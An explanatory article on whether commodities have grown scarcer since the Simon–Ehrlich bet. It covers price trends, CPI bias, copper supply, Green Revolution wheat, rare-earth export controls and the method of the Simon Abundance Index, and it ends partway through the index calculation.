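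Metal prices rose sharply in 2026. The World Bank (2026) index of metal and mineral prices reached a record in May, before adjusting for inflation, after conflict in the Middle East, trouble at mines and output limits in producing countries. Tin averaged about $54,000 a ton in the third quarter, more than three times its 2015 price, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED, *Global price of Tin*). Copper hit a record $14,779 a ton in London on 8 September, Reuters reported in *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026).

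Refiners turn tungsten ore into a powder called ammonium paratungstate, which cost $331 a unit in Rotterdam at the start of 2025. By September 2026 it cost about $3,000, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Global Tungsten Market's Quintuple Dilemma* (2026). If Simon and Ehrlich had made their bet at the start of 2025, Ehrlich's $200 of tungsten would have been worth about $1,800 by then, and he would have won even if the other four metals had become worthless.

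But in China the same powder cost about $1,000, and at that price the tungsten would be worth only about $600. By November, Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China's* (2026) reported an even wider relative gap. Simon had ruled out materials that governments controlled, and tungsten in 2026 fails that test at least as clearly as tin did in 1980.

Anyone who took Ehrlich's side in 2016 and settled in the autumn of 2026 would have won by a wide margin, though the size of the win would have depended on the week. Copper in New York fell 15 percent in November alone and finished the month about 20 percent below its September record, according to Dow Jones' *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026).

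### Oil and timber

At least two other similar bets have been settled. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, an investment banker who expected world oil production to peak soon, bet that oil would average $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. He made the bet with John Tierney, the journalist who had written about the Simon–Ehrlich bet in 1990. Oil averaged about $80, or a little over $70 in 2005 dollars, so Tierney won.

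The result supported Simon's view less than it seemed to. Oil had cost about $65 when they made the bet, so its price had risen slightly after inflation. Simmons lost because he had predicted a price three times too high, but he would have won under the terms of the 1980 bet, which counted any real increase.

David Murphy argued on the website The Oil Drum that both bets were faulty because they assumed that only depletion would affect prices. In *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses*, Giberson doubts that any of the four men who made the bets believed that. He grants that a public bet between two people can't establish which view of the world is right, but he thinks calling the winners lucky doesn't help settle the question either.

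Simon lost a later bet on timber. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted price of timber would be lower in five years. Timber prices went up, and Simon paid early, in 1997.

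## Have commodities become cheaper over the long run?

The bet covered only a small part of what the world mines and grows. Copper, nickel, tin and chromium made up about 2.5 percent of the value of the 40 commodities in *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks 2017), which does not include tungsten, the bet's fifth metal. The paper covers prices from 1850 to 2015 for goods whose output in 2011 was worth $8.7 trillion.

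He divided each price by the US consumer price index (CPI), then used a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend (movements that take more than 70 years) from shorter cycles. The table shows how much the trend had changed by 2015 for the median commodity in each group. Soft commodities are mostly crops such as coffee, cotton, sugar and rubber.

| Group | Commodities | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
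|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 5 | −72% | −72% | −54% |
| Soft commodities | 11 | −70% | −65% | −52% |
| Animal products | 4 | +3% | −7% | −27% |
| Minerals (iron ore, potash etc.) | 5 | −73% | −11% | −39% |
| Metals | 9 | −29% | +7% | −4% |
| Energy | 3 | +92% | +152% | +79% |
| Precious metals | 3 | +46% | +67% | +51% |

Between 1900 and 2015, 29 of the 40 commodities became cheaper, including every grain and every soft commodity. Wheat prices fell by 81 percent and rubber prices by 95 percent. But oil cost more than four times as much in 2015 as in 1900, and natural gas nearly twice as much.

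Jacks nevertheless concludes that commodities as a whole have become modestly more expensive. He weights each one by its share of the total value produced in 1975, when oil alone accounted for 24 percent. His index rose by about 23 percent from 1900 (0.18 percent a year), 34 percent from 1950 (0.45 percent a year) and 5 percent from 1975 (0.13 percent a year).

Using 2011 weights produces a far larger rise because the goods whose prices rose most count most. An early draft with 30 commodities and 2011 weights put the increase since 1900 at 252 percent, according to Mining.com's *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*. Equal weights have the opposite fault, since rye, with an output of $5.6 billion in 2011, would count as much as oil, with $3.2 trillion.

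How to weight commodities depends on the question. Oil accounts for far more of the world's spending on raw materials than rye does. But Simon's theory was about what happens to any material when people want more of it, so each commodity is a separate test. An unweighted count is therefore fairer, and it comes out 29 to 11 in his favor.

The choice of goods also explains why some economists have found a steep fall. Jacks cites Cashin and McDermott, who estimated that real commodity prices had dropped by about 1 percent a year since the mid-nineteenth century. Their index contained only metals and soft commodities, and soft commodities have fallen in price more than almost anything else.

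Jacks thinks long-run price trends differ mainly between commodities that people grow and those they take out of the ground. Prices fell most consistently for crops, which farmers can replant every year. That is strong evidence against Ehrlich's famine forecast, but weaker evidence against the exhaustion of copper or oil, where people worry about using up a fixed stock.

The rise in energy prices is not clear evidence of depletion either. Jacks notes that the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, largely controlled the world oil price until 1973. According to the World Bank's *Commodity Prices*, oil rose from $2.81 a barrel in 1973 to $10.97 in 1974, after Arab producers cut exports. The amount of oil in the ground had barely changed. Gold is similar, since the US Treasury fixed its price for decades.

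### Four metals since 1840

Martin Stuermer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, studied fewer commodities over a slightly longer period. His *150 Years of Boom and Bust* (2014) uses yearly prices and output of copper, lead, tin and zinc from 1840 to 2010, and the version published in 2016 extends the data to 2014.

He separated price changes caused by demand from those caused by supply and found that demand mattered more. A jump in demand affected prices for up to 15 years, and a disruption to mining for up to five. Rapid industrialization has repeatedly pushed metal prices up, but they have then returned to flat or falling trends.

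In a 2013 draft he reported that the linear trends for the four metals were either significantly negative or too weak to distinguish from zero. Jacks's figures for the same metals are similar. From 1850 to 2015 the trend fell by 54 percent for copper, 60 percent for lead and 27 percent for zinc, and it rose by 31 percent for tin.

Stuermer and Jacks disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Stuermer studied four industrial metals, which Jacks also places between farm goods and energy, in a group whose price trend is contested. Their results show that demand for these metals grew enormously without any lasting general rise in their measured real prices, but they do not show the steady fall Simon expected.

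### Commodities against manufactured goods

In 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer argued that the prices of primary commodities, meaning raw materials and unprocessed farm goods, tend to fall relative to the prices of manufactured goods. One reason they gave was that people spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials as they get richer. Another was that factory workers in rich countries could turn higher productivity into higher wages, while competition forced commodity producers to pass their gains on to buyers as lower prices. Simon would have welcomed this trend, but Prebisch and Singer saw it as a problem because poor countries that exported coffee or copper would be able to buy fewer and fewer machines with their earnings.

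The evidence for the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis is mixed for single commodities and stronger for commodities as a group. Around 1990 the economist John Cuddington compared the prices of 26 commodities with those of manufactured goods. Sixteen had no significant trend, five fell and five rose.

Longer records give more support to the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), David Harvey and his colleagues tested 25 commodities using data going back to the seventeenth century. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2017) built combined price series for 1650 to 2010 and found a downward trend over the whole period. The decline mostly gets steeper across the four periods they identify, which begin in 1650, 1821, 1873 and 1947. They also found that commodity prices tended to fall faster when world output grew faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth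 makes raw materials scarce.

But comparing commodity prices with the prices of manufactured goods is complicated by changes in quality. A ton of copper is the same product it was in 1900, while a car or a telephone is not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Three Graphs Resource Pessimists Don't Want You to See*, which otherwise supports the optimists, acknowledges that improvements in manufactured goods may explain part of the relative fall in commodity prices. If a new car costs twice as much as an old one but is twice as good, the price of cars hasn't really risen. A price index that misses the improvement makes copper look cheaper than it is. Fernandez (2012), in *Trends in real commodity prices*, found that the choice of price index played a key role in whether the data supported Prebisch and Singer.

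### If inflation is overstated

The same problem affects consumer prices. A consumer price index (CPI) overstates inflation if statisticians miss improvements in quality, add new products late or ignore shoppers switching to cheaper goods when prices rise. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American CPI was overstating inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

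An error of that size looks harmless, but it compounds. Suppose the index overstates inflation by 1 percent a year:

1. A kilogram of some metal costs $1 at the start of a century and $30 at the end. The CPI also rises 30-fold, so the measured real price is flat.
2. Over 100 years the error multiplies the index by 1.01^100, or 2.70. Consumer prices really rose only about 11-fold (30 / 2.70).
3. In the first year's money, the metal now costs $30 / 11.1, or $2.70. Its real price has risen 2.7 times.

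Svedberg and Tilton (2003, later published as *The Real, real price of nonrenewable resources*, 2006) applied this kind of correction to copper. Its real price had a significant downward trend before the correction, but either no trend or a significant upward one afterward, depending on how large a bias they assumed. They concluded that real prices are weaker evidence of declining resource scarcity than most people think.

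Cuddington (2010), in *Long-term trends in the Real real prices of primary commodities*, replied that correcting for the bias does not require rebuilding the price series. If prices grow at a roughly constant percentage rate, the corrected trend is the published trend plus the bias. With a bias of 1 percent a year, a measured fall of 0.5 percent a year becomes a rise of 0.5 percent.

This shortcut makes it easy to check how fragile a result is. On Jacks's figures, the trend price of copper fell by about 0.3 percent a year from 1900 and about 0.5 percent a year from 1850. A bias of just over half a percentage point a year would turn both falls into rises.

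Correcting for a bias of 1 percent a year multiplies the 2015 price of each of Jacks's 40 commodities by about 3.1 relative to 1900. After this correction, any commodity whose measured price fell by less than 68 percent became more expensive, and the number that became cheaper drops from 29 to 15. Wheat, rice, corn, sugar, cotton and aluminum still became cheaper, but copper, lead, zinc, nickel and iron ore did not.

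That calculation assumes the same bias in every year since 1900, which nobody can verify, since Boskin's estimate was for the 1990s. Small differences in the assumed bias matter a lot over such a long period. A study of mineral depletion published by IIED, a London research institute, plots the price of oil from 1870 to 1997 with inflation reduced by 0.75 percentage points a year and again by 1.25 points. The first correction multiplies the 1997 price by about 2.6 and the second by about 4.8. Jacks did not correct for the bias, but he points out that it would make his estimates of rising prices too low.

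Cuddington's other objection was statistical. Some price series behave like a random walk, in which each year's change starts from the previous year's price and nothing pulls the price back toward a trend, so it can move far in one direction by chance. When he treated copper prices this way, he could not distinguish their trend from zero, with or without the correction. Svedberg and Tilton (2011) accepted the point but maintained that economists should still correct for the bias.

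Economists also dispute whether resource prices are random walks. Lee, List and Strazicich, in *Nonrenewable Resource Prices*, tested 11 of them from 1870 to 1990, rejected the random walk for every one, and found that prices moved around trends that occasionally shifted. That makes a trend easier to measure between shifts but riskier to project, because the next shift may come at any time.

### Why the starting year matters

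Commodity prices move in cycles that last for decades, so the choice of start and end years affects the measured long-run trend, just as it affected the results when the bet was rerun.

A cycle starts when a large economy industrializes or rebuilds and its demand for metal and fuel jumps. Existing mines and oil fields are working near capacity, and opening a new mine can take ten years or more, so the price rises and stays high. New supply often arrives after demand has slowed, and the price falls below its trend. Companies then cut investment, as they did in the copper slump of the 1980s, and this helps start the next cycle.

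Jacks counted 91 complete cycles in which a price rose at least 20 percent above its trend. They lasted 31 to 38 years on average, depending on the era, and most peaked 10 to 20 years after they began. Many of the peaks came in the 1910s, 1940s and 1970s. He links them to American industrialization, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, and the world wars. In 2015, half of his 40 commodities were still in a cycle that had begun between 1994 and 1999.

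The distortion shrinks as the record gets longer. If a price with no trend starts at its normal level and ends 50 percent above it, it seems to grow by 1 percent a year over 40 years, but by only 0.25 percent a year over 165. That is a reason to prefer long records, although even Jacks's trends are uncertain, because they come from a filter that isolates movements longer than 70 years, and 115 years of data cover fewer than two of these.

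The World Bank's yearly prices show the effect over shorter periods. The next table compares prices in 1960, 1980 and 2000 with those in the latest year of each series, adjusted for US consumer price inflation. Early prices for aluminum and beef come from the same World Bank dataset, and the 2025 prices come from the World Bank's *CMO April 2026 Forecasts* (2026).

| | Latest year | Since 1960 | Since 1980 | Since 2000 |
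|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2025 | +35% | +17% | +193% |
| Aluminum | 2025 | −53% | −62% | −9% |
| Gold | 2025 | +797% | +45% | +560% |
| Crude oil | 2016 | +224% | −60% | +9% |
| Base metals index | 2016 | −39% | −52% | +15% |
| Farm products index | 2016 | −50% | −56% | +31% |
| Beef | 2016 | −34% | −51% | +46% |
| Cotton | 2016 | −69% | −73% | −10% |

Six of the eight became cheaper measured from 1980, but six became more expensive measured from 2000. Oil, the base metals, farm products and beef all change sign between the two columns. Neither year is a neutral starting point, because 1980 was near the top of a price cycle and 2000 was near the bottom. The Simon Abundance Index also starts from 1980.

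The end year matters as much as the start year. Compared with 1980, oil was 3 percent more expensive in 2011 but 60 percent cheaper in 2016. 1960 looks like a safer start year because commodity prices were fairly calm, but the price of gold was fixed then and the price of oil was controlled. If the CPI overstates inflation by 1 percent a year, farm prices have fallen by about 12 percent since 1960 rather than by half.

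Prices have continued to move in different directions. According to the World Bank (2026), gold rose 44 percent from 2024 to 2025, to an average of $3,442 an ounce, and silver rose 41 percent. Aluminum and copper each rose 9 percent, while lead fell 5 percent, iron ore 8 percent, and world sugar about 18 percent.

### What became cheaper

Simon's claim that raw materials had become cheaper on every reasonable measure is too strong. Most crops did become cheaper over the twentieth century, and the biggest falls, such as those for wheat, sugar and cotton, remain after correcting for overstated inflation. Oil and natural gas did not become cheaper relative to consumer prices. For industrial metals, the result depends on the metal and on the bias in the CPI. The size of that bias is too uncertain to tell whether copper became cheaper.

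Measuring against wages changes the answer, as it did in the reruns of the bet. Blue-collar pay has risen nearly eightfold relative to consumer prices since 1900, while even oil, which had the largest increase of Jacks's 40 commodities, rose to only about 4.4 times its 1900 real price. All 40 therefore became cheaper for an American blue-collar worker, and this comparison avoids the CPI bias because it needs no price index. But a commodity can become more affordable either because it is easier to produce or because workers are more productive at other things, and the second explains the change for oil since 1900.

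## How has supply kept ahead of demand?

After adjusting for consumer prices, copper cost about a fifth less in 2025 than in 1900, a difference small enough that an error in the price index could account for it. Yet mines produced 23 million tons in 2025, 46 times the roughly half a million tons they produced in 1900. Harvests have also grown faster than the population since Ehrlich forecast famine.

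In Simon's theory, a shortage raises the price, and people respond by using less, finding more, substituting something else or recycling. The histories of copper, grain and rare earths show which of these responses contributed most and how long each took.

| | World mine output of copper (million tons) | Real price (1998 dollars per ton) | World reserves (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.5 | 7,000 | |
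| 1932 | 0.9 | 1,520 | |
| 1970 | 5.9 | 5,375 | 280 |
| 1995 | 10.0 | 3,262 | 325 |
| 2000 | 13.2 | 1,841 | 340 |
| 2025 | 23 | about 5,500 | 980 |

The price varied in between. But Our World in Data finds that prices of all five metals in the bet have mostly fluctuated around a fairly constant level while output rose enormously, so Ritchie's view is closer to Simon's than to Ehrlich's.

### Mining poorer ore

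In 1900 most American copper came from rich veins, and miners could send much of the ore straight to a smelter, according to Edelstein in the U.S. Geological Survey's yearbook for 2000. *Copper Production Technology* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, describes what companies did as the best ore ran out.

By the late 1800s, the ore in one Arizona district held only 4 to 5 percent copper, too little to smelt directly at a profit. At Bingham Canyon in Utah, prospectors had found a huge mass of rock with about 2 percent copper. The engineer Daniel Jackling calculated that it would be profitable to process in large enough quantities, and in 1907 he opened a mill that could handle 5,000 tons of ore a day. His company then cut costs further by digging the ore from an open pit with steam shovels.

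Flotation made even poorer ore worth mining. Workers grind the ore to a powder, mix it with water and chemicals and blow air through it. The copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise as a froth, leaving most of the waste rock behind. Smelters then receive a concentrate with 20 to 30 percent copper. By 1935 the mining company Phelps Dodge had shown that mining ore with only 0.75 percent copper could be profitable, even with copper at 10 cents a pound.

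The main later invention was solvent extraction, which uses an organic solvent to separate dissolved copper from weak acid. It is part of the acid process for oxide ores that helped lower copper prices in the 1980s.

Apart from this process, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the basic methods in use in 1988 were 65 years old. Since about 1920, companies had cut costs mostly with bigger machines and many small improvements.

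Energy use shows how far the improvements offset the poorer ore. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) gives the figures for one ton of pure copper. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, ignoring copper lost in processing.

| | Copper in the ore | Energy per ton of copper | Ore per ton of copper | Energy per ton of ore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1.7% | 70 gigajoules | 59 tons | 1.2 gigajoules |
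| 1970 | 1.3% | 53 gigajoules | 77 tons | 0.7 gigajoules |
| 2010 | 0.7% | 69 gigajoules | 143 tons | 0.5 gigajoules |

Energy use per ton of copper was nearly the same in 2010 as in 1930, which Philibert and Arndt attribute to technology. It fell by 24 percent from 1930 to 1970, as technology improved faster than the ore got worse, then rose by 30 percent from 1970 to 2010, when the ore got worse faster than technology improved.

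The trend has continued since. The average grade of Chilean ore has fallen by 30 percent in 15 years, according to Gorain, Nayak and Miranda. The amount of ore processed by the world's concentrators rose by 44 percent over a recent ten-year period, but copper output grew by only about a quarter in roughly the same years.

Philibert and Arndt expect electric trucks and better grinding to make up for the decline. They also cite an estimate that mining is only about a third as energy-efficient as it could be, which leaves room for at most about a threefold improvement.

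Copper production depends on cheap energy. In 2000, power prices in the western United States jumped, and the operator of a Montana copper mine shut its mill and blamed the cost of electricity. Phelps Dodge reported that higher energy costs added about 4 cents to the cost of producing a pound of copper that year, when a pound sold for about 88 cents.

### Why copper reserves kept growing

In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tons. Since then mines have produced about 712 million tons, and the latest estimate of reserves is 980 million, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*.

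The copper mined since 1970 and the reserves that remain total 1,692 million tons, six times the reserves of 1970. That already exceeds the fivefold increase that *The Limits to Growth* allowed for. Mine output has grown by about 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 4.6 percent the book projected for copper use.

Additions to copper reserves have roughly kept pace with mining, so dividing reserves by yearly output doesn't show when copper will run out. In 1970 this ratio was 47 years, which implied that copper would run out in 2017. In 2025, after 55 years of mining, it was 43 years. *Long Term Availability of Copper*, from the International Copper Study Group (ICSG), an intergovernmental group that tracks the copper market, gives an average of 38 years since 1960.

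The number stays about the same because reserves are what the USGS calls a "working inventory". Before a company can count ore as reserves, it has to drill enough holes to prove the ore is there and worth mining. Drilling costs money, so few companies prove ore they don't plan to dig for 50 years. The years of supply held in reserves therefore don't show when the ore will run out.

The division does work for a single mine, but it fails for the whole world because companies can open new mines. *The Nature and Use of Copper Reserve and Resource Data*, also from the Geological Survey, uses it to estimate when each existing mine will close, and so how much copper must come from new ones.

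Reserves also grew unevenly. From 1970 to 1995 companies added about 245 million tons, or 10 million a year, slightly more than they mined. Since 1995 they have added almost 40 million a year. The real price fell by about 40 percent in the first period, and in 2025 it was about two-thirds higher than in 1995, so some of the later growth probably came from known ore that became profitable to mine.

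This fits the part of Simon's theory in which a high price leads to new supply. His last step, in which the price falls below its level before the shortage, has not happened since 1995.

The totals are also inexact, because the Survey compiles them from governments and companies that use different definitions, and it carries some national figures forward for years without new information. It lists 100 million tons of copper for Australia, though only 27 million meet the stricter standard that applies to mining companies there, according to Flanagan. But the 73-million-ton difference is small compared with the growth since 1970.

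Estimates of what lies beyond reserves have grown too. In 1970 geologists put the world's copper resources, discovered and undiscovered, at 1.6 billion tons. The current estimate is 5 billion tons, which excludes most deposits more than a kilometer deep.

### Using less copper and recycling it

Mining companies met demand for copper mainly by finding more, but buyers also switched to other materials. Aluminum conducts only 61 percent as well as copper for the same thickness, but it weighs a third as much, so power companies routinely use it for overhead lines. It doesn't suit motors and other places where a thicker wire won't fit. Optical fiber has replaced copper in telephone networks, and plastic has replaced it in drainpipes.

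Using less has had a smaller effect. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate that a 20 percent cut in the copper used in buildings would lower world copper demand in 2050 by about 5 percent.

Recycling supplies about a third of the copper the world uses, but this overstates how much comes from old products. Flanagan estimates that in the United States in 2025, about 760,000 tons of recycled copper came from factory offcuts, which never reached a customer, and only 160,000 tons from discarded goods. Copper from discarded goods met about 7 percent of American consumption, down from 28 percent in 1980, partly because much of the scrap now goes abroad for processing.

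Recycling also can't keep up with a growing market. Most copper stays in buildings and cables for decades, so today's scrap comes from the much smaller amount people bought a generation ago. Even if all of it were recycled, mines would still have to supply the growth.

### Wheat and the famine forecast

The year Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, 1968, was also the year of a record wheat harvest in India and Pakistan. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had done much of the work behind it, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. Borlaug (1970), in *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, gives the harvests in millions of tons:

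| | 1965 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | Rise since 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 12.3 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 63% |
| Pakistan | 4.6 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 83% |

The 1965 crop had itself been a record. India's population grew by about 12 percent over the same five years.

Nitrogen fertilizer increases grain yields, but the old tall wheat varieties grew top-heavy and fell over when given more of it. Borlaug's team in Mexico crossed their wheat with an extremely short Japanese variety called Norin 10. The resulting short plants stayed upright, and potential yield rose from 4.5 to 9 tons per hectare.

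The old varieties produced about 10 extra kilos of grain for each kilo of nitrogen, and the new ones produced 20 to 25. At that rate India needed 310,000 to 385,000 tons of nitrogen to grow its extra 7.7 million tons of wheat. Its farmers used about 660,000 tons more nitrogen on all crops in 1970 than in 1965, so the fertilizer could account for the whole rise in wheat. But it worked so well only because farmers had the new seed and grew most of the crop on irrigated land.

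The nitrogen came from factories that make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas. The ammonia is a substitute for manure and mined nitrates. The air holds far more nitrogen than farmers could ever use, so the limit is the energy it takes to make the ammonia.

World cereal yields rose from about 1.8 tons per hectare in 1970 to just over 4 tons in the early 2020s, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Food supply per person grew from about 2,400 kilocalories a day to nearly 3,000, even though the world population more than doubled. Nitrogen fertilizer use more than tripled, growing faster than yields.

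Severe famines still occurred after 1970, including in Bangladesh in 1974, Ethiopia in the mid-1980s and North Korea in the 1990s. But famines killed an estimated few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had forecast. His later figure of ten million or more a year is harder to check because it covered everyone who starved, not only people in famines. The chance of dying in a famine has fallen further since the 1970s, and most famines since 1980 have involved war or a government that kept food from people.

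Borlaug did not think growing more food would end hunger. In 1970 he estimated that half the world was undernourished and that a 30 percent larger cereal harvest would be enough in theory, but many hungry people could not afford the extra grain. In *The Green Revolution Revisited and the Road Ahead* (2000), he still named poverty as the main obstacle to sharing food fairly.

When the price of copper rises, buyers can use less by running thinner wire or switching to aluminum. When grain becomes expensive, poor families use less of it by going hungry. People can switch from one grain to another, as Indians did in 1970 when rice was short and wheat was not, but nothing replaces food as a whole. Almost all of the response therefore had to come from growing more food.

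### Who paid for the research?

Green Revolution wheat does not fit well with Simon's picture of inventors drawn by high prices and protected by secure property rights. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began the research in 1943, about 25 years before the big harvests in Asia. They wanted to make Mexico self-sufficient in wheat, and nobody involved expected to own the result. Borlaug cites an estimate that the research returned 750 percent a year on the money spent between 1943 and 1964.

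A private company would have struggled to earn much of that. Farmers can save part of a wheat crop and sow it the next year, so they need to buy a new variety only once. The copying that spreads knowledge in Simon's theory also discourages private investors from spending enough to produce it.

Governments also had to help farmers use the seed. Borlaug stressed the need for guaranteed grain prices, credit and fertilizer, and India imported 18,000 tons of Mexican seed in 1966 alone. With this help, farmers responded to profit much as Simon would have expected. Borlaug estimated that their net income per hectare rose from $37 with local wheat to $162 with the new wheat.

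Borlaug thought the Green Revolution's success was temporary. It had given people "a breathing space" and could feed the world for about three decades if countries carried it through, but the success would last only if population growth slowed. Borlaug's *Acceptance Speech* (1970) called for people working on food production and population control to join forces. Kovarik says Borlaug agreed with Ehrlich on this point.

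The breathing space has lasted well beyond 2000, but population growth also slowed, from about 2 percent a year when Borlaug spoke to less than 1 percent now. If it had stayed at 2 percent, there would be about 11 billion people today instead of a little over 8 billion. Nobody can tell from the record whether farmers would also have fed the extra 3 billion.

### China's rare-earth embargo

The responses to copper and wheat scarcity took decades, but in 2010 the world had to deal with a shortage of rare earths within months. Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, catalysts and electronics. *Politics, Markets, and Rare Commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) describes how China, which supplied more than 90 percent of them, cut off exports to Japan during a territorial dispute.

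Rare earths are misleadingly named, since their concentration in ore is similar to copper's. The shortage came from China's control of mining and refining, not from depletion, so it is evidence of how well buyers adapt but not of how much is in the ground.

They adapted well. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, treat the embargo as a best case for anyone who wants sanctions to hurt, and find that market adjustments kept the cost to Japan low. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, from the website where Pooley and Tupy also write, describes what people did:

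- **Using less:** magnet makers changed their alloys so that each magnet needed less rare earth.
- **Substituting:** oil refineries temporarily used other catalysts, and some manufacturers switched to technologies that needed no rare-earth magnets.
- **Smuggling:** thousands of small Chinese miners kept selling, and their output left through neighboring countries.
- **Finding more:** companies opened or reopened mines outside China, but these came too late to do much about the crisis.

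Recycling hardly mattered. Prices spiked in 2011 and, by this account, soon fell back to where they had been before the crisis.

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* found that China's restrictions also led foreign industries that used rare earths to develop new technology, and that the effect may have been strong enough to leave those industries better off. This is the best evidence in the episode for Simon's claim that a shortage can leave people better off than before.

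The new mines did less well. The American company Molycorp restarted a large mine in California when prices were high and went bankrupt in 2015, after prices had fallen. In fifteen years, buyers have found other sources of ore but have not replaced the Chinese refineries. China now mines only about 60 percent of the world's rare earths but still refines 85 to 90 percent of them, according to Philibert and Arndt.

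China used that position again in April 2025, when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of some rare earths and the magnets made from them. An article on Human Progress predicted that markets would undermine the restrictions, as they had after 2010.

The adjustment still caused some disruption. Ford stopped a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it was short of magnets. The new controls were also harder to get around than the 2010 embargo, because exporters needed a license to sell to any country, whereas the embargo applied only to Japan. China restricts much more than rare earths. USGS's *Value of U.S. Mineral Production Rose Last Year* (2026) counts 14 minerals, including antimony and tungsten, that China restricts from export to the United States.

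Tungsten, whose export China has restricted since February 2025, is the clearest comparison with 2010. In November 2026 the Canadian Mining Journal reported that Western prices were nearly four times China's. A gap that wide should make smuggling very profitable, so its persistence suggests that China is policing its borders better than it did in 2010. New mines may eventually close the gap, but they take years to open, and their owners could go bankrupt, as Molycorp did, if China lifts its controls.

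### Phosphorus and helium

Simon argued that people want a material only for what it does. That holds for copper wire, but phosphorus in fertilizer is an exception, because every living cell needs phosphorus for its DNA and for storing energy, and no other element can take its place. India's farmers needed it for the new wheat, and used about half as much phosphate as nitrogen.

Nitrogen comes from the air, but phosphate comes almost entirely from rock. The world's known reserves of phosphate rock are about 300 times yearly output, so a shortage of ore is unlikely any time soon. But Morocco holds most of those reserves and could still cause a shortage by limiting exports. The United States added phosphate rock to its list of critical minerals in November 2025.

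The other three responses still work for phosphorus. Farmers can apply it more precisely, and companies can look for more phosphate rock. Using phosphorus does not destroy it, so people can recover it from manure and sewage. But much of what farmers spread ends up in soil, rivers and the sea, where it is too dilute to be worth collecting.

Helium is harder to replace in some uses than in others. Welders can use argon instead, and weather balloons can fly on hydrogen. But helium stays liquid at 4 degrees above absolute zero, a lower temperature than any other coolant can reach, and most hospital MRI scanners rely on it to keep their magnets superconducting. Scientists are working on magnets that work at higher temperatures and would not need helium.

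Efforts to use less helium have gone further. Some new MRI scanners seal in a few liters of liquid helium, where older ones held more than a thousand. Laboratories can also capture the gas that boils off and liquefy it again. They have to do this before it escapes, because air contains only about five parts of helium per million, and extracting it from air costs far more than getting it from natural gas.

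## How is the Simon Abundance Index calculated?

Pooley and Tupy's index multiplies the amount of 50 commodities that an hour of work buys by the world's population. Its inputs are commodity prices, hourly income and population. The index was 100 in 1980 and 636.4 in 2025, according to Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), the latest yearly update.

### The 50 commodities

The World Bank supplies 43 of the prices and the International Monetary Fund supplies the other seven. Pooley and Tupy began with 1980 because many of the price series don't go back any further. The bet happened to start in the same year.

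| Group | Number | Commodities |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drink | 24 | bananas, barley, beef, chicken, cocoa, coconut oil, coffee, fish meal, groundnuts, lamb, maize, oranges, palm oil, pork, rapeseed oil, rice, salmon, shrimp, sorghum, soybeans, sugar, sunflower oil, tea, wheat |
| Raw materials | 10 | cotton, fertilizer, hides, logs, plywood, pulpwood, rubber, sawn wood, tobacco, wool |
| Metals | 7 | aluminum, copper, iron ore, lead, nickel, tin, zinc |
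| Energy | 6 | coal, crude oil, uranium, and natural gas in Europe, Japan and the United States |
| Precious metals | 3 | gold, platinum, silver |

Every commodity makes up 2 percent of the basket, so oranges have the same weight as crude oil. In 2018 Pooley and Tupy put metals at 20 percent of the basket and raw materials at 14 percent, but their list has 7 metals and 10 raw materials, so they probably swapped the two figures.

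Natural gas gets 6 percent of the weight because its three regional markets are largely independent, while five kinds of fertilizer share one entry. Of the metals in the bet, the basket includes only copper, nickel and tin, so the recent jump in tungsten prices doesn't affect the index. Pooley and Tupy think Simon would have objected to gold and silver, which people both use and hold as savings. They kept the two metals to avoid accusations of cherry-picking.

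### Time prices

A time price is how long someone has to work to buy something. It equals the item's price divided by the person's hourly income. Someone earning $10 an hour has to work 6 minutes to buy a $1 item. If the price rises to $1.10 and pay rises to $12 an hour, the time price falls to 5 minutes and 30 seconds. Pooley and Tupy's essay for Cato Unbound mistakenly gives 5 minutes and 24 seconds.

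The item costs 10 percent more than before but is easier to afford, because pay rose 20 percent. Its time price fell by 8.3 percent (1.10 / 1.20 = 0.917). Inflation cancels out because the price and the wage are both in the money of the day. If every price and wage doubled, all time prices would stay the same.

Nobody publishes an hourly wage for the whole world, so Pooley and Tupy estimate one by dividing gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, by the hours people worked. GDP comes from the World Bank and hours from the Conference Board, a business research group. The 2026 edition covers 42 countries, with 85.9 percent of the world's GDP and 66.3 percent of its people. Pooley and Tupy assume that people in other countries gained at the average rate, and call this conservative because many poorer countries grew faster. They acknowledged on Human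 Progress in 2019 that GDP is not the same as wages, but argued that the index depends on GDP's growth, not its level.

### From prices to 636.4

1. For each commodity, divide the time price in 2025 by the time price in 1980. A result of 0.5 means that it takes half as much work to buy.
2. Average the 50 results. The average for 2025 was 0.291, a fall of 70.9 percent, so what took an hour to earn in 1980 took about 17 and a half minutes.
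3. Divide 1 by that average to get personal resource abundance. An hour's work bought 1 / 0.291 = 3.44 times as much as in 1980.
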